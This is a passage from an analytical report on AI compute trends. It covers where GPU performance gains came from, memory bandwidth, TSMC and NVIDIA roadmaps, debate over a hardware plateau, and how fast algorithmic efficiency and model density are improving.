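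Other evidence favoured the optimists. Part of the roadmap's delay came from new ways to save space without shrinking the wires, such as moving the power supply to the back of the chip. The speed of AI accelerators also increased much more than their transistor density. The record is evidence against assuming that manufacturers will approach the density ceiling at the old pace, but it gives no reason to think they have reached it.

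### What a limit can and cannot date

Physics can show that a chip design will not work below a certain size or energy, but forecasting when manufacturers will reach that limit also requires an assumption about how fast they will approach it. Epoch AI assumed that progress would continue as it had over the previous 15 years, and acknowledged that rising research costs might slow it.

Because process size shrinks exponentially, the forecast date is fairly insensitive to the assumed physical limit. If process size halves every 4.8 years, halving the limit delays the plateau by only 4.8 years, and lowering it from 3 to 0.7 nm delays the plateau by about ten. This is why a very uncertain limit could produce a forecast range only eight years wide. The date is sensitive to the rate of shrinkage, because if process size took twice as long to halve, the remaining time before the limit would double.

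If transistors shrink more slowly, chips would therefore reach their final speed later than 2035, but users would notice smaller gains well before then. To someone choosing when to replace a graphics card, these smaller gains would look like an early plateau.

The forecast date of a plateau depends as much on the quantity being forecast as on its trend. In the central estimate by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, energy efficiency can keep improving at past rates until about 2038 to 2043. *Predicting GPU Performance* gives median dates of 2030 and 2033 for a plateau in FP32 speed. Both results can be right, because FP32 speed can level off while designers continue to reduce the energy used by four-bit arithmetic. This literature has no comparable estimate of when memory bandwidth will stop growing.

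## Where recent chip gains came from and what manufacturers plan

Smaller transistors account for only a small part of the speed AI chips have gained since 2012, so an end to shrinking would remove one of several sources of progress. Most of the gain came from changes in chip design, and designers can make some of those changes only once.

### The sources of a 5,000-fold gain

*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) breaks down the performance gain of GPUs made by NVIDIA, where Dally is chief scientist. Performance rose from about 4 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024. Dally attributes this 5,000-fold increase to five factors, which multiply to 4,800. The third column gives each factor's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

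| Source | Factor | Share | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to four | 32 | 41% | Two halvings before one bit |
| Instructions that multiply whole matrices | 12.5 | 30% | About a tenth |
| Smaller transistors, from "28 nm" to "4 nm" | 3 | 13% | Continues slowly |
| Skipping parameters that are zero | 2 | 8% | Uncertain |
| Two pieces of silicon in one package | 2 | 8% | Repeatable, at extra cost |

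The comparison favors the newer chip because it sets 32-bit arithmetic on the K20X against four-bit arithmetic on the B200, and the B200's figure applies only to sparse models. The B200 also draws more power. Dally puts the efficiency gain at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the speed gain.

Matrix instructions save energy by spreading the overhead of each instruction over many operations. Fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting the numbers takes about 30 picojoules on the 45 nm process that Dally uses for comparison. One multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead used 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. In 2017 NVIDIA introduced tensor cores, which multiply two 4 × 4 matrices in one instruction. The 128 operations involved use 110 picojoules, while the overhead is still 30. According to Dally's *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture (2026), the overhead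 in current GPUs is about 11%, so removing all of it would save only about a tenth of the energy.

Skipping zeros works only if a developer has set two of every four parameters to zero and retrained the model to compensate. Dally spent several years trying to exploit irregular patterns of zeros before NVIDIA settled on this fixed pattern. A stricter pattern might double the speed again, but it would remove more of the model's parameters.

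Dally credits the move from 28 nm to 4 nm manufacturing processes with a threefold gain in performance per watt, or about 10% a year over 12 years. The numbers in the process names differ by a factor of seven, but Dally notes that the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. The threefold figure probably understates the contribution of smaller transistors, because it covers only performance per watt. Smaller transistors also made room on the chip for the tensor cores and for larger on-chip memory.

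The B200 contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, each as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, a maximum area called the reticle limit. Adding dies can make a package many times faster, but two dies use about twice the silicon and power of one.

Dally had earlier put the gain over the ten years up to the H100 at 1,000-fold, in Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). Comparing his two accounts shows that the B200's extra speed came from four-bit numbers (a factor of 2), a second die (another factor of 2) and the manufacturing process (only 1.2).

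Neither account includes links between chips. Dally estimates that the computation needed to train a leading model grew 10 million-fold from 2012 to 2024. Faster GPUs supplied a factor of 5,000, and using more of them supplied the remaining factor of 2,000. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs closely enough to run one large model as a single machine. Buyers can keep linking more GPUs for as long as they can pay for the chips and electricity.

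### How far number formats can still shrink

A circuit that multiplies two numbers must combine every bit of one with every bit of the other. Halving the number of bits in both therefore cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. The energy needed to move a number is proportional to its length, so it falls only by half.

In practice, the speed gained by halving the number of bits has varied. Dally credits the two halvings from 32 to eight bits with a 16-fold gain, and the halving from eight to four with a twofold one. NVIDIA promised that its Rubin rack would deliver 1.2 exaflops (million trillion operations per second) in FP8 and 3.6 in FP4, according to GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap* (2025). The threefold difference means that the designers devoted extra circuitry to FP4.

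For a person using a model at home, reducing memory traffic matters more, and halving it can at most double the speed. The table shows the maximum speed, calculated as in the first section, for a dense model with 30 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. At four bits and below, the calculation adds half a bit per parameter for scale factors, as in NVFP4.

| Bits per number | Bits with scale factors | Size of model | Ceiling, tokens per second | Gain over the row above |
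|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 60 GB | 30 | |
| 8 | 8 | 30 GB | 60 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 16.9 GB | 106 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 9.4 GB | 191 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5.6 GB | 319 | 1.7 |

The first two rows are hypothetical because neither version leaves enough of the card's 32 GB for the cache and overhead. Going from four bits to one would triple the ceiling, with each step less than doubling it because the scale factors do not shrink. The model would also have to remain useful at one bit per parameter, which is far from certain.

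Four-bit numbers work well only with careful scaling, which sets the range that their 16 possible values cover. If the range includes the largest parameters, the steps between values are wide and the many small parameters become inaccurate. Cutting the range short makes the steps finer but misrepresents the few large parameters. Dally reports that at the best cut-off, where the two errors are equal, four bits are almost as accurate as six normally are.

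Dally expects number formats to shrink to "quite a bit less than four bits". He mentions arithmetic coding, which gives common values shorter codes and can average less than one bit per value. Another option is to store the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. In his four-bit example, this reduces the worst rounding error from 13% to 9%. Logarithmic numbers would make arithmetic more efficient but take as much memory as other numbers of the same length. Dally concedes that the step after FP4 will be harder than the step from FP32 to FP16.

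### What a dollar of AI chips buys

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation. For each quarter it applied this formula to 24 chip models:

**performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)**

Popular chips therefore count for more than rare ones. Epoch AI defines performance as peak speed multiplied by the bits per number. The B200's headline rates are 10,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 20,000 trillion in FP4, and both come to 80,000 trillion bit-operations per second. Halving the bits does not by itself raise performance on this measure, so it cannot explain the 49%.

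The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, because performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between them. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Three years of data with only one change of generation are weak evidence for a long-term trend.

Epoch AI also compares NVIDIA's GB300 with its P100 of 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars but is roughly 200 times as fast, so it offers 37 times the performance per dollar. That is again a gain of 49% a year over nine years. But the P100 had no tensor cores, so the comparison includes a large one-time gain from adding them.

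Prices also include profit margins, which can change even if the technology doesn't. Google's TPU v6e appears 5.9 times as cost-effective as an H100, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the H100 at what NVIDIA's customers pay. If competition reduced NVIDIA's margins, performance per dollar could keep rising for a while after chips stopped improving.

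### Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly

Epoch AI's measure of price-performance leaves out memory. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy gives both arithmetic and memory figures for successive generations of TPUs, Google's AI accelerators. From TPU v2 to TPU v7, peak 16-bit speed rose 50-fold, from 46 to 2,300 trillion operations per second. But memory bandwidth and capacity each rose only 12-fold, bandwidth from 600 to 7,370 GB per second and capacity from 16 to 192 GB.

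TPU v7 came about eight years after TPU v2, and over that period computing speed grew by 63% a year and memory bandwidth by 37%. TPU v2 could perform 77 operations in the time it took to read one byte, and TPU v7 can perform 312. The newer chip therefore needs four times as much work per byte to stay busy. Datacentres supply that work by processing many requests together (batching), but a single user generating one answer at a time does not supply enough.

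These TPUs all use HBM. According to Hennessy's slides, HBM has 15 times the bandwidth per channel of the memory modules in an ordinary computer and uses a quarter of the power per access. It does not shorten the wait for the first byte. Consumer cards use GDDR instead, and their bandwidth has grown even more slowly. The RTX 5090, released a little over four years after the RTX 3090, has 1.9 times its memory bandwidth, an increase of about 16% a year.

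The density of on-chip memory has already fallen behind that of the arithmetic circuits, and Hennessy expects the gap to widen, so on-chip memory is not an easy solution.

### What TSMC plans after 2 nm

TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the chips discussed so far. It started volume production of N2, its "2 nm" process, in late 2025. The names of later processes begin with A for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre. Like the older names, these aren't literal measurements. The table combines data from TSMC (2025) and TSMC (2026), except for the date of A16, which comes from TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026).

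| Process | Planned production | What TSMC claims |
|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | Power delivery from the back of the chip |
| N2U | 2028 | 3–4% faster or 8–10% less power than N2P, a variant of N2, and 2–3% denser |
| A14 | 2028 | Up to 15% faster or up to 30% less power than N2, and over 20% denser |
| A13 | 2029 | 6% less area than A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 with power delivery from the back |

Density would rise by about 28% in the four years from N2 to A13. At the earlier pace of doubling every 2.5 years, it would triple in that time, so the slowdown in density growth since 2020 would continue.

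Energy use looks better. If A14 cuts power by 30% at the same speed, a chip could do 1.4 times as much work per watt as on N2. Spread over three years, that is up to 13% a year, slightly more than the 10% a year that Dally attributes to process technology since 2012. TSMC's plans therefore imply that process technology will continue to provide small gains until 2030, without a return to rapid shrinking.

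Backside power delivery reduces crowding in a chip's wiring. Power lines and signal wires normally both run in layers above the transistors. Moving the power lines underneath leaves more room for signal wires and allows shorter, thicker power lines, which lose less voltage. According to Bits&Chips, TSMC uses this feature in A16 and A12, its processes for AI and high-performance computing, but not in A14 and A13, which are aimed at phones and PCs.

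All of TSMC's processes from N2 on use nanosheet transistors, in which the gate surrounds several thin horizontal sheets of silicon. A possible successor is the complementary transistor, or CFET. Logic circuits need two types of transistor, one that conducts when the gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. Today they sit side by side, and a CFET would stack them. This could save much of the area they occupy without making either one smaller, but TSMC's announced processes up to 2029 do not include it. A CFET would also have only two layers of transistors, compared with the hundred layers that Veedrac imagined. Hennessy considers building multiple layers within a single chip impractical because of the manufacturing steps involved.

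### Larger packages and stacked chips

TSMC plans to enlarge packages much faster than it shrinks transistors. Its CoWoS technology mounts several dies and stacks of HBM side by side on a shared, densely wired base. The largest version in production covers 5.5 times the reticle limit. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026) reports that more than 98% of these packages work. TSMC plans a version for 2028 that covers 14 times the reticle limit, with room for about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of HBM. A larger one is due in 2029, along with a system that covers 40 times the reticle limit.

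Manufacturers can also stack dies to reduce the energy needed to move data. Dally estimates that, at 45 nm, reading a word from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit takes about 5 picojoules. Reading it from a large memory spread over the chip takes about 50 picojoules, 45 of them to carry the address and data across the chip. Reading it from outside the chip takes roughly ten times that. If memory sits directly above the logic, data travels only a short vertical distance, and thousands of connections can work at once.

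HBM shortens the path between memory and processor by placing a stack of memory chips beside the processor. TSMC now offers to make the bottom chip of an HBM4 stack, the base die, on its logic processes, so that the die can do more than pass data along. Placing the stack on top of the processor would shorten the path further, but it would also trap the processor's heat beneath the memory. Hennessy lists cooling, the density of connections and manufacturing yield as the main obstacles to stacking at high density. TSMC plans to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029 and promises 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as in stacks of two N2 dies.

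NVIDIA's announced generations depend heavily on these techniques. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes a rhythm of a new GPU architecture about every two years and an updated product every year:

- **Rubin Ultra (2027)** will have four dies, 1 TB of HBM4e memory and 100,000 trillion operations per second in FP4, according to TechPowerUp (2025). Jon Peddie Research (2026) reports that NVIDIA will combine 144 of these GPUs in a rack.
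- **Feynman (2028)** will stack GPU dies on top of one another and use custom HBM, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026).

Rubin Ultra has exactly twice Rubin's headline FP4 speed and twice as many dies, so the planned gain comes entirely from adding silicon. NVIDIA also plans to join several racks into one system, with versions called NVL576 for Rubin Ultra and NVL1152 for Feynman (Patel, Xie and Nishball, *Nvidia*, 2026). Optical links would help at that scale. TSMC claims that placing the optical parts inside the chip package makes them twice as power-efficient as a plug-in module on the circuit board.

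NVIDIA also wants to serve each user faster. Dally cites about 250 tokens per second for each user on Blackwell systems and hopes for 2,500 to 5,000. He says this will require higher effective memory bandwidth and shorter delays in communication between chips.

### How reliable past roadmaps were

Manufacturers' plans for the next year or two have mostly held to within about a year. NVIDIA first showed Rubin on its roadmap in June 2024, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026), and the chip is in production in 2026 as planned. TSMC's A16 slipped from 2026 to 2027. In 2025 TSMC scheduled its wafer-sized system, SoW-X, for 2027, but in 2026 it gave 2029 as the date for the 40-reticle version. These may be two different versions rather than one delayed by two years.

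Performance claims are harder to interpret than dates. In 2025 NVIDIA said that a Rubin rack would be three times as fast as a Blackwell Ultra rack. Both racks hold 72 GPUs, and by the dense FP4 rates that NVIDIA now lists, the Rubin rack is 2.3 times as fast. The company has also lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth since June. Product names can also mislead. NVIDIA called the 2025 version of the Rubin rack NVL144 because it counted each of the 144 dies, but dividing the rack's 3.6 exaflops by 50,000 trillion FLOP/s per Rubin GPU gives 72 GPUs.

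Long-range roadmaps have been less reliable. The IRDS moved one of its wiring targets from 2028 to 2033 (see the previous section). According to Hennessy's slides, the industry's earlier joint roadmap lasted 25 years and ended about ten years ago because the task had become "too hard".

TSMC's dated plans stop at 2029 and NVIDIA's at 2028, so product plans offer no direct evidence about the mid-2030s. Research institutes such as imec in Belgium and KAIST in South Korea publish longer roadmaps, and KAIST's roadmap for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) extends to 2038. These roadmaps describe what researchers expect to become possible, and manufacturers have no obligation to follow them.

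### The argument that GPU gains are nearly exhausted

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University known for his work on quantisation, describes the past decade of GPU gains in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) as a series of one-off improvements: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, HBM, a unit that copies blocks of data, eight-bit arithmetic and four-bit arithmetic. He argues that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and have since gained only from such features. He thinks the last generation with significant improvements has already appeared, and that improvements to whole racks will run out in 2026 or 2027.

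Dettmers's physical argument is that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data must still travel across the chip, and a larger memory is slower because parts of it are farther away. He writes that engineers could easily build a chip with 10 exaflops of arithmetic, but its memory could not supply the data needed to use it. Dally's energy figures and the TPU trend support this. However, Dettmers's description of the area devoted to arithmetic as trivial is too strong as a general rule. In Hennessy's breakdown of TPU v2, arithmetic took up 39% of the silicon and memory 44%.

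Dettmers also thinks number formats can offer only trade-offs from now on. Based on his research on quantisation, he expects new formats to either save memory but compute less efficiently, or compute faster but use more memory. The first trade-off would still help home users. Most of a consumer card's arithmetic capacity is idle while it generates an answer, so using some of that capacity to read fewer bytes would make the card faster, provided that the model's quality held up.

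The claim about 2018 does not fit Epoch AI's data. On Epoch AI's scale, the H100 delivered 0.80 units of performance per dollar at its 2023 price, and the GB300 delivered 2.33 in late 2025. Both chips have tensor cores, and the measure excludes gains from shorter number formats, so neither explains the increase. Rubin has since raised memory bandwidth to 2.4 times that of Blackwell Ultra. But Dettmers did allow for better HBM and packaging, which account for much of the recent progress. His case is stronger for energy efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic, where Rubin performs only 1.6 times as much per watt as the four-year-old H100.

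Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and a vice president at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers use existing chips poorly. Leading training runs often reach only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and running finished models (inference) often stays below 10%. Fu adds that the models available at the time were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of newer chips. Dettmers and Fu continued the discussion in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed memory movement and Fu stressed better software and systems.

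Fu's reply is compatible with a hardware plateau. If training runs now use 20% of peak speed, perfect software could make them at most five times as fast on the same chips, equal to several years of progress at recent rates. A single home user would gain little from better arithmetic code, because the GPU is underused while it waits for memory. To speed up home use, software would have to produce more text each time the GPU reads the model's parameters.

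Dally's position lies between the two. He sees diminishing returns from manufacturing but expects "a bunch of doublings" from design, though NVIDIA, his employer, has an interest in that being true. In 2024 he estimated that better sparsity, number formats and data movement could still make hardware about ten times more efficient. At the pace of the previous 12 years, designers would achieve that gain in about four years, so it would last into the 2030s only if progress slowed.

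An NVIDIA test chip shows that some of this room for improvement exists. Made on a 5 nm process, it performed 95.6 trillion four-bit operations per second per watt when half of its input values were zero, about five times Rubin's dense rate. It reached this efficiency at 0.46 volts, and its clock speed ranged from 152 to 1,760 megahertz. A product running at the low end of that range would need many more arithmetic units to reach the same total speed, and the efficiency figure excludes the energy used to read external memory.

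### Which gains can reach a consumer card

Consumer cards have received new number formats and tensor cores along with datacentre chips, and could also benefit from formats below four bits. They can use new manufacturing processes too, although NVIDIA kept the RTX 5090 on the same 4 nm class of process as the RTX 4090. Moving from N2 to A14 would allow up to 1.4 times as much arithmetic within a fixed power limit. A card could have power delivered through the back of the chip only if its designer chose one of TSMC's processes for high-performance computing.

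Most of the other planned gains require more silicon, special packaging or HBM. The RTX 5090's single die measures about 750 square millimetres, and the reticle limit is about 860. A future card's die could therefore grow by only about 15% before the card needed a second one, which would add the cost of joining the two. A CoWoS package with ten dies would need far more power than a home PC can supply, and larger racks and optical links don't help someone with one card.

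Stacked GPU dies might eventually suit consumer cards, since they save space and shorten wires. But they also concentrate heat, and the RTX 5090 already draws 575 watts. NVIDIA has announced die stacking only for datacentre chips.

Gains in memory matter most for language models. After Rubin, NVIDIA plans to use HBM4e and custom HBM for faster memory. Bandwidth on consumer cards, which use GDDR memory, would rise about 4.5-fold in ten years if it continued to grow by 16% a year. Datacentre bandwidth would rise 23-fold if it grew by 37% a year, as it has on TPUs. The datacentre lead, now 11-fold between Rubin and the RTX 5090, would then exceed 50-fold. Consumer cards would still generate text several times as fast as they do today with a model of the same size.

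## Whether software gains can continue when hardware gains slow

If chips plateau in the 2030s, consumer cards will keep getting more useful only if the models they run keep improving. Better model designs, training methods and data have so far reduced the computation needed for a given result, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. These gains could continue after hardware plateaus, unless they have depended on a growing supply of chips.

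### The falling cost of a fixed score

Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks, or standard tests, has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. This estimate comes from an Epoch AI study that tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) sets out the study in full, and *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises it. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. On a logarithmic scale, the overall decline was six times as fast as the decline in the price of computing power, which implies a fall of about 1.5-fold a year for hardware.

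In one example, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop in cost. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but they give the release date of the smaller o3-mini.

That drop is equivalent to about 80-fold a year, far above the average, because prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. They initially fall 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later they fall 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, the early rate partly reflects shrinking profits, and the later rate is a better measure of technical progress.

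Readers of the summary raised two objections. Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investors may be subsidising the low prices. But a constant subsidy would not affect how fast prices fall, and a growing one would have to be enormous to explain the decline. Even if companies had charged their full costs at the start and only a tenth of them three years later, costs would still have fallen about sixfold a year.

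The other objection, from a reader called Mira, is harder to answer. Mira argued that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and that these costs probably fall much more slowly. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although those two models lead its index of benchmark results. The 13-fold figure therefore describes test scores, and nobody has published a comparable series for completed work.

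### Separating software from hardware and competition

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price per token for a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. That method doesn't account for reasoning models, which may have a low price per token but write many more tokens for each answer.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them. They then fitted the logarithm of this cost to the model's score and the date, with the date term giving the change at a fixed score. The main analysis covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

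To isolate software progress, they removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. They removed the effect of competition by looking at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them because any company with suitable chips can host them. They then divided the remaining price decline by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, assuming that the cost of computing falls 30% a year. The table gives the yearly price reductions, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. AIME refers to a set of practice problems modelled on an American school mathematics competition.

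| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4–11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2–9.6) | 3.2-fold (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3–25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9–11.3) | 3.3-fold (1.4–7.9) |

This leaves algorithmic efficiency improving about threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues may have attributed slightly too much of the gain to hardware, because the Epoch AI source they cite estimated that performance per dollar rises 30% a year. Using that factor of 1.3 would raise the software gain to about 3.6-fold, while using the 49% a year that Epoch AI later estimated for AI chips would give about 3.1-fold. The choice of hardware figure therefore matters much less than the wide confidence intervals.

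The threefold gain also describes only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from cheaper hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models were pursuing goals other than low price, such as speed. The threefold gain also includes any improvements missing from the hardware figure, possibly better batching, which is of little use to one person running a model at home.

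Progress also depended strongly on the level of performance. Among all models, the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. Roodman's slowdown with age shows the same pattern. Software seems to reduce the cost of a new ability quickly at first and more slowly later.

### What five years of software progress would give

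The hardware share of the yearly gain is easy to remove. For open-weight models on GPQA Diamond:

**software gain = total gain ÷ hardware gain = 4.6 ÷ 1.43 = 3.2**

Hardware contributed about a quarter of the total on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how much software alone would contribute over five years at three rates. The middle rate is half of threefold progress on a logarithmic scale. The lowest rate is calculated by dividing the 1.7-fold decline for the lowest GPQA Diamond scores by 1.43.

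| Software gain per year | Five years of software alone | Five years with hardware gains too | Time for software alone to match that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 243-fold | 1,450-fold | 6.6 years |
| 1.73-fold | 16-fold | 93-fold | 8.3 years |
| 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold | 15-fold | 15 years |

In every row, losing hardware progress reduces the total gain over five years by a factor of six. Software progress at the threefold rate would make up that loss in less than two years, but at the lowest rate it would take ten. A hardware plateau would therefore do much more harm once software progress slowed.

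A 243-fold fall in cost would not make a model 243 times smaller or faster on a home PC. Some of the saving comes from fewer tokens per answer, which would help a home user directly, and some from mixture-of-experts models, which reduce computation but not memory. In November 2025 these models offered the best value among open-weight models at moderate and high cost, while dense models did so only at the lowest scores.

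Developers have also achieved many of their best scores by spending more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the most capable models on benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. At a fixed cost, GPQA Diamond scores improved at only about half the usual rate. The slower rate is more relevant to a person with one graphics card, who can put more computing into each answer only by waiting longer. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a similar concern about costs that recur with every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the burden may not last, because the cost of any given ability falls so quickly. Home users therefore get each new ability after a delay, which is short only while software progress is fast.

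### Gains that appear only at large scale

The calculation above assumed that software would keep improving at the same rate without better hardware. The history of training methods gives reason to doubt this. Ho and others estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where that gain came from.

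They trained small models with and without individual improvements and compared the computation each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the computation by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old baseline because their effects overlapped.

The baseline was an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one token at a time and was standard before 2017. Its successor, the transformer, underlies today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of training computation. The advantage was about 8-fold at the accuracy of their smallest models and 29-fold at a higher accuracy. They extrapolated that it would be about 77-fold at the scale of 2017.

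They then extrapolated all the gains to a typical 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations:

- Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer gives 352-fold.
- Dividing computation better between model size and training data gives 3.7-fold.
- Everything else gives about 2.6-fold.

The total software gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two items that depend on scale account for 88% of its logarithm. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total might be only 20-fold. Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would predict a larger hardware gain of 32-fold over a decade.

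This implies that growing computation produced much of the apparent software progress. In the extrapolation, the efficiency of a modern mixture-of-experts transformer relative to an LSTM rises about 63% a year while training computation grows 4.1-fold a year, which is a 2.2-fold gain for each tenfold increase in computation. If computation grew only 1.4-fold a year, the same relationship would give a gain of about 12% a year. The same model has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary dense transformer, so measuring against that baseline shows no progress over time.

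However, the extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a model for a home PC. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling between the two designs by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they did not run experiments on training data, which they think could be important, and their study ends in 2023, before reasoning models. They cite an estimate that reasoning training was worth a tenfold increase in computation, though answers then take more computation to produce.

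The finding also concerns the computation for training, not for running the finished model. According to Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a dense model with 30 billion parameters would need 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, 500 times as many as the 2023 run in the extrapolation. A model small enough for a consumer card can therefore benefit from large-scale training if a well-funded developer trains and releases it.

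### When spending on computation stops growing

Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting on the forum LessWrong, argues that training computation has grown mainly because companies spent more on it. The system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had about 24,000 chips. A site under construction in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. Computing power would grow 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year, while the cost of a system grew 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a leading training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 cost barely plausible and the 2030 cost out of reach unless AI has transformed the economy by then.

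Once spending stops growing, computation can grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, a rate Nesov estimates at 1.4-fold a year. Training systems might become 2,000 times as powerful from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

The argument depends on chip price-performance continuing to improve. If those gains ended too, a constant budget would buy the same computing power every year, and training runs would stop growing. The two slowdowns could easily coincide around the early 2030s. Software progress would then weaken when consumer cards depended on it most.

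Commenters on Nesov's post expected a milder slowdown. One estimated that chip production would keep growing 1.3-fold a year and performance per area of silicon 1.2-fold, a combined 1.56-fold a year. Another expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink. Nesov replied that eliminating those margins would save at most about 60% of a system's cost and bring the 2,000-fold increase forward by less than three years. The second commenter also expected software progress to slow later than hardware, because researchers would first learn to use their existing chips better. If growth in computation slowed sharply by 2029, this commenter expected progress to become visibly slower around 2031 or 2032.

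Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from construction times. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one or two years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing a model. Investors therefore wait longer to see whether the last increase paid off. On this estimate, the first trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, whereas simple extrapolation gives 2030.

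Epoch AI also explains that this would slow software progress because, with less new computing power, researchers could run only fewer or smaller experiments and would find fewer improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that small experiments may fail to reveal methods that work best at large scale. However, companies sometimes build much faster than usual. The AI company xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and automated construction or chip design could shorten the delays further.

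Spending on computation has not slowed yet. Epoch AI (2026) reports that Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. At fourfold growth, it would be spending a trillion dollars a year by about the end of 2028. Growth this fast must therefore end within a few years, which agrees with Nesov's timing, unless AI brings in revenue on a comparable scale.

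### How much ability fits in a small model

Cheaper answers from a datacentre do not necessarily mean that better models fit in a card's memory. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured the ability packed into each parameter. They trained six reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and used them to predict how scores would rise with size. For any other model, they worked out how many parameters a reference model would need to reach the same score, and divided:

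**capability density = parameters a reference model would need ÷ parameters the model has**

A model has a density of two if it performs as well as a reference model with twice as many parameters. Across 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. That is about 12-fold a year, close to Roodman's 13-fold fall in prices. Four months after Mistral 7B was released, MiniCPM matched its performance with 2.4 billion parameters, about a third as many.

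Xiao and colleagues point out that this gain multiplies any gain from better chips. Tsinghua University, where half of them work, presents higher density as a way to run better AI on small devices. The team develops the MiniCPM models, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

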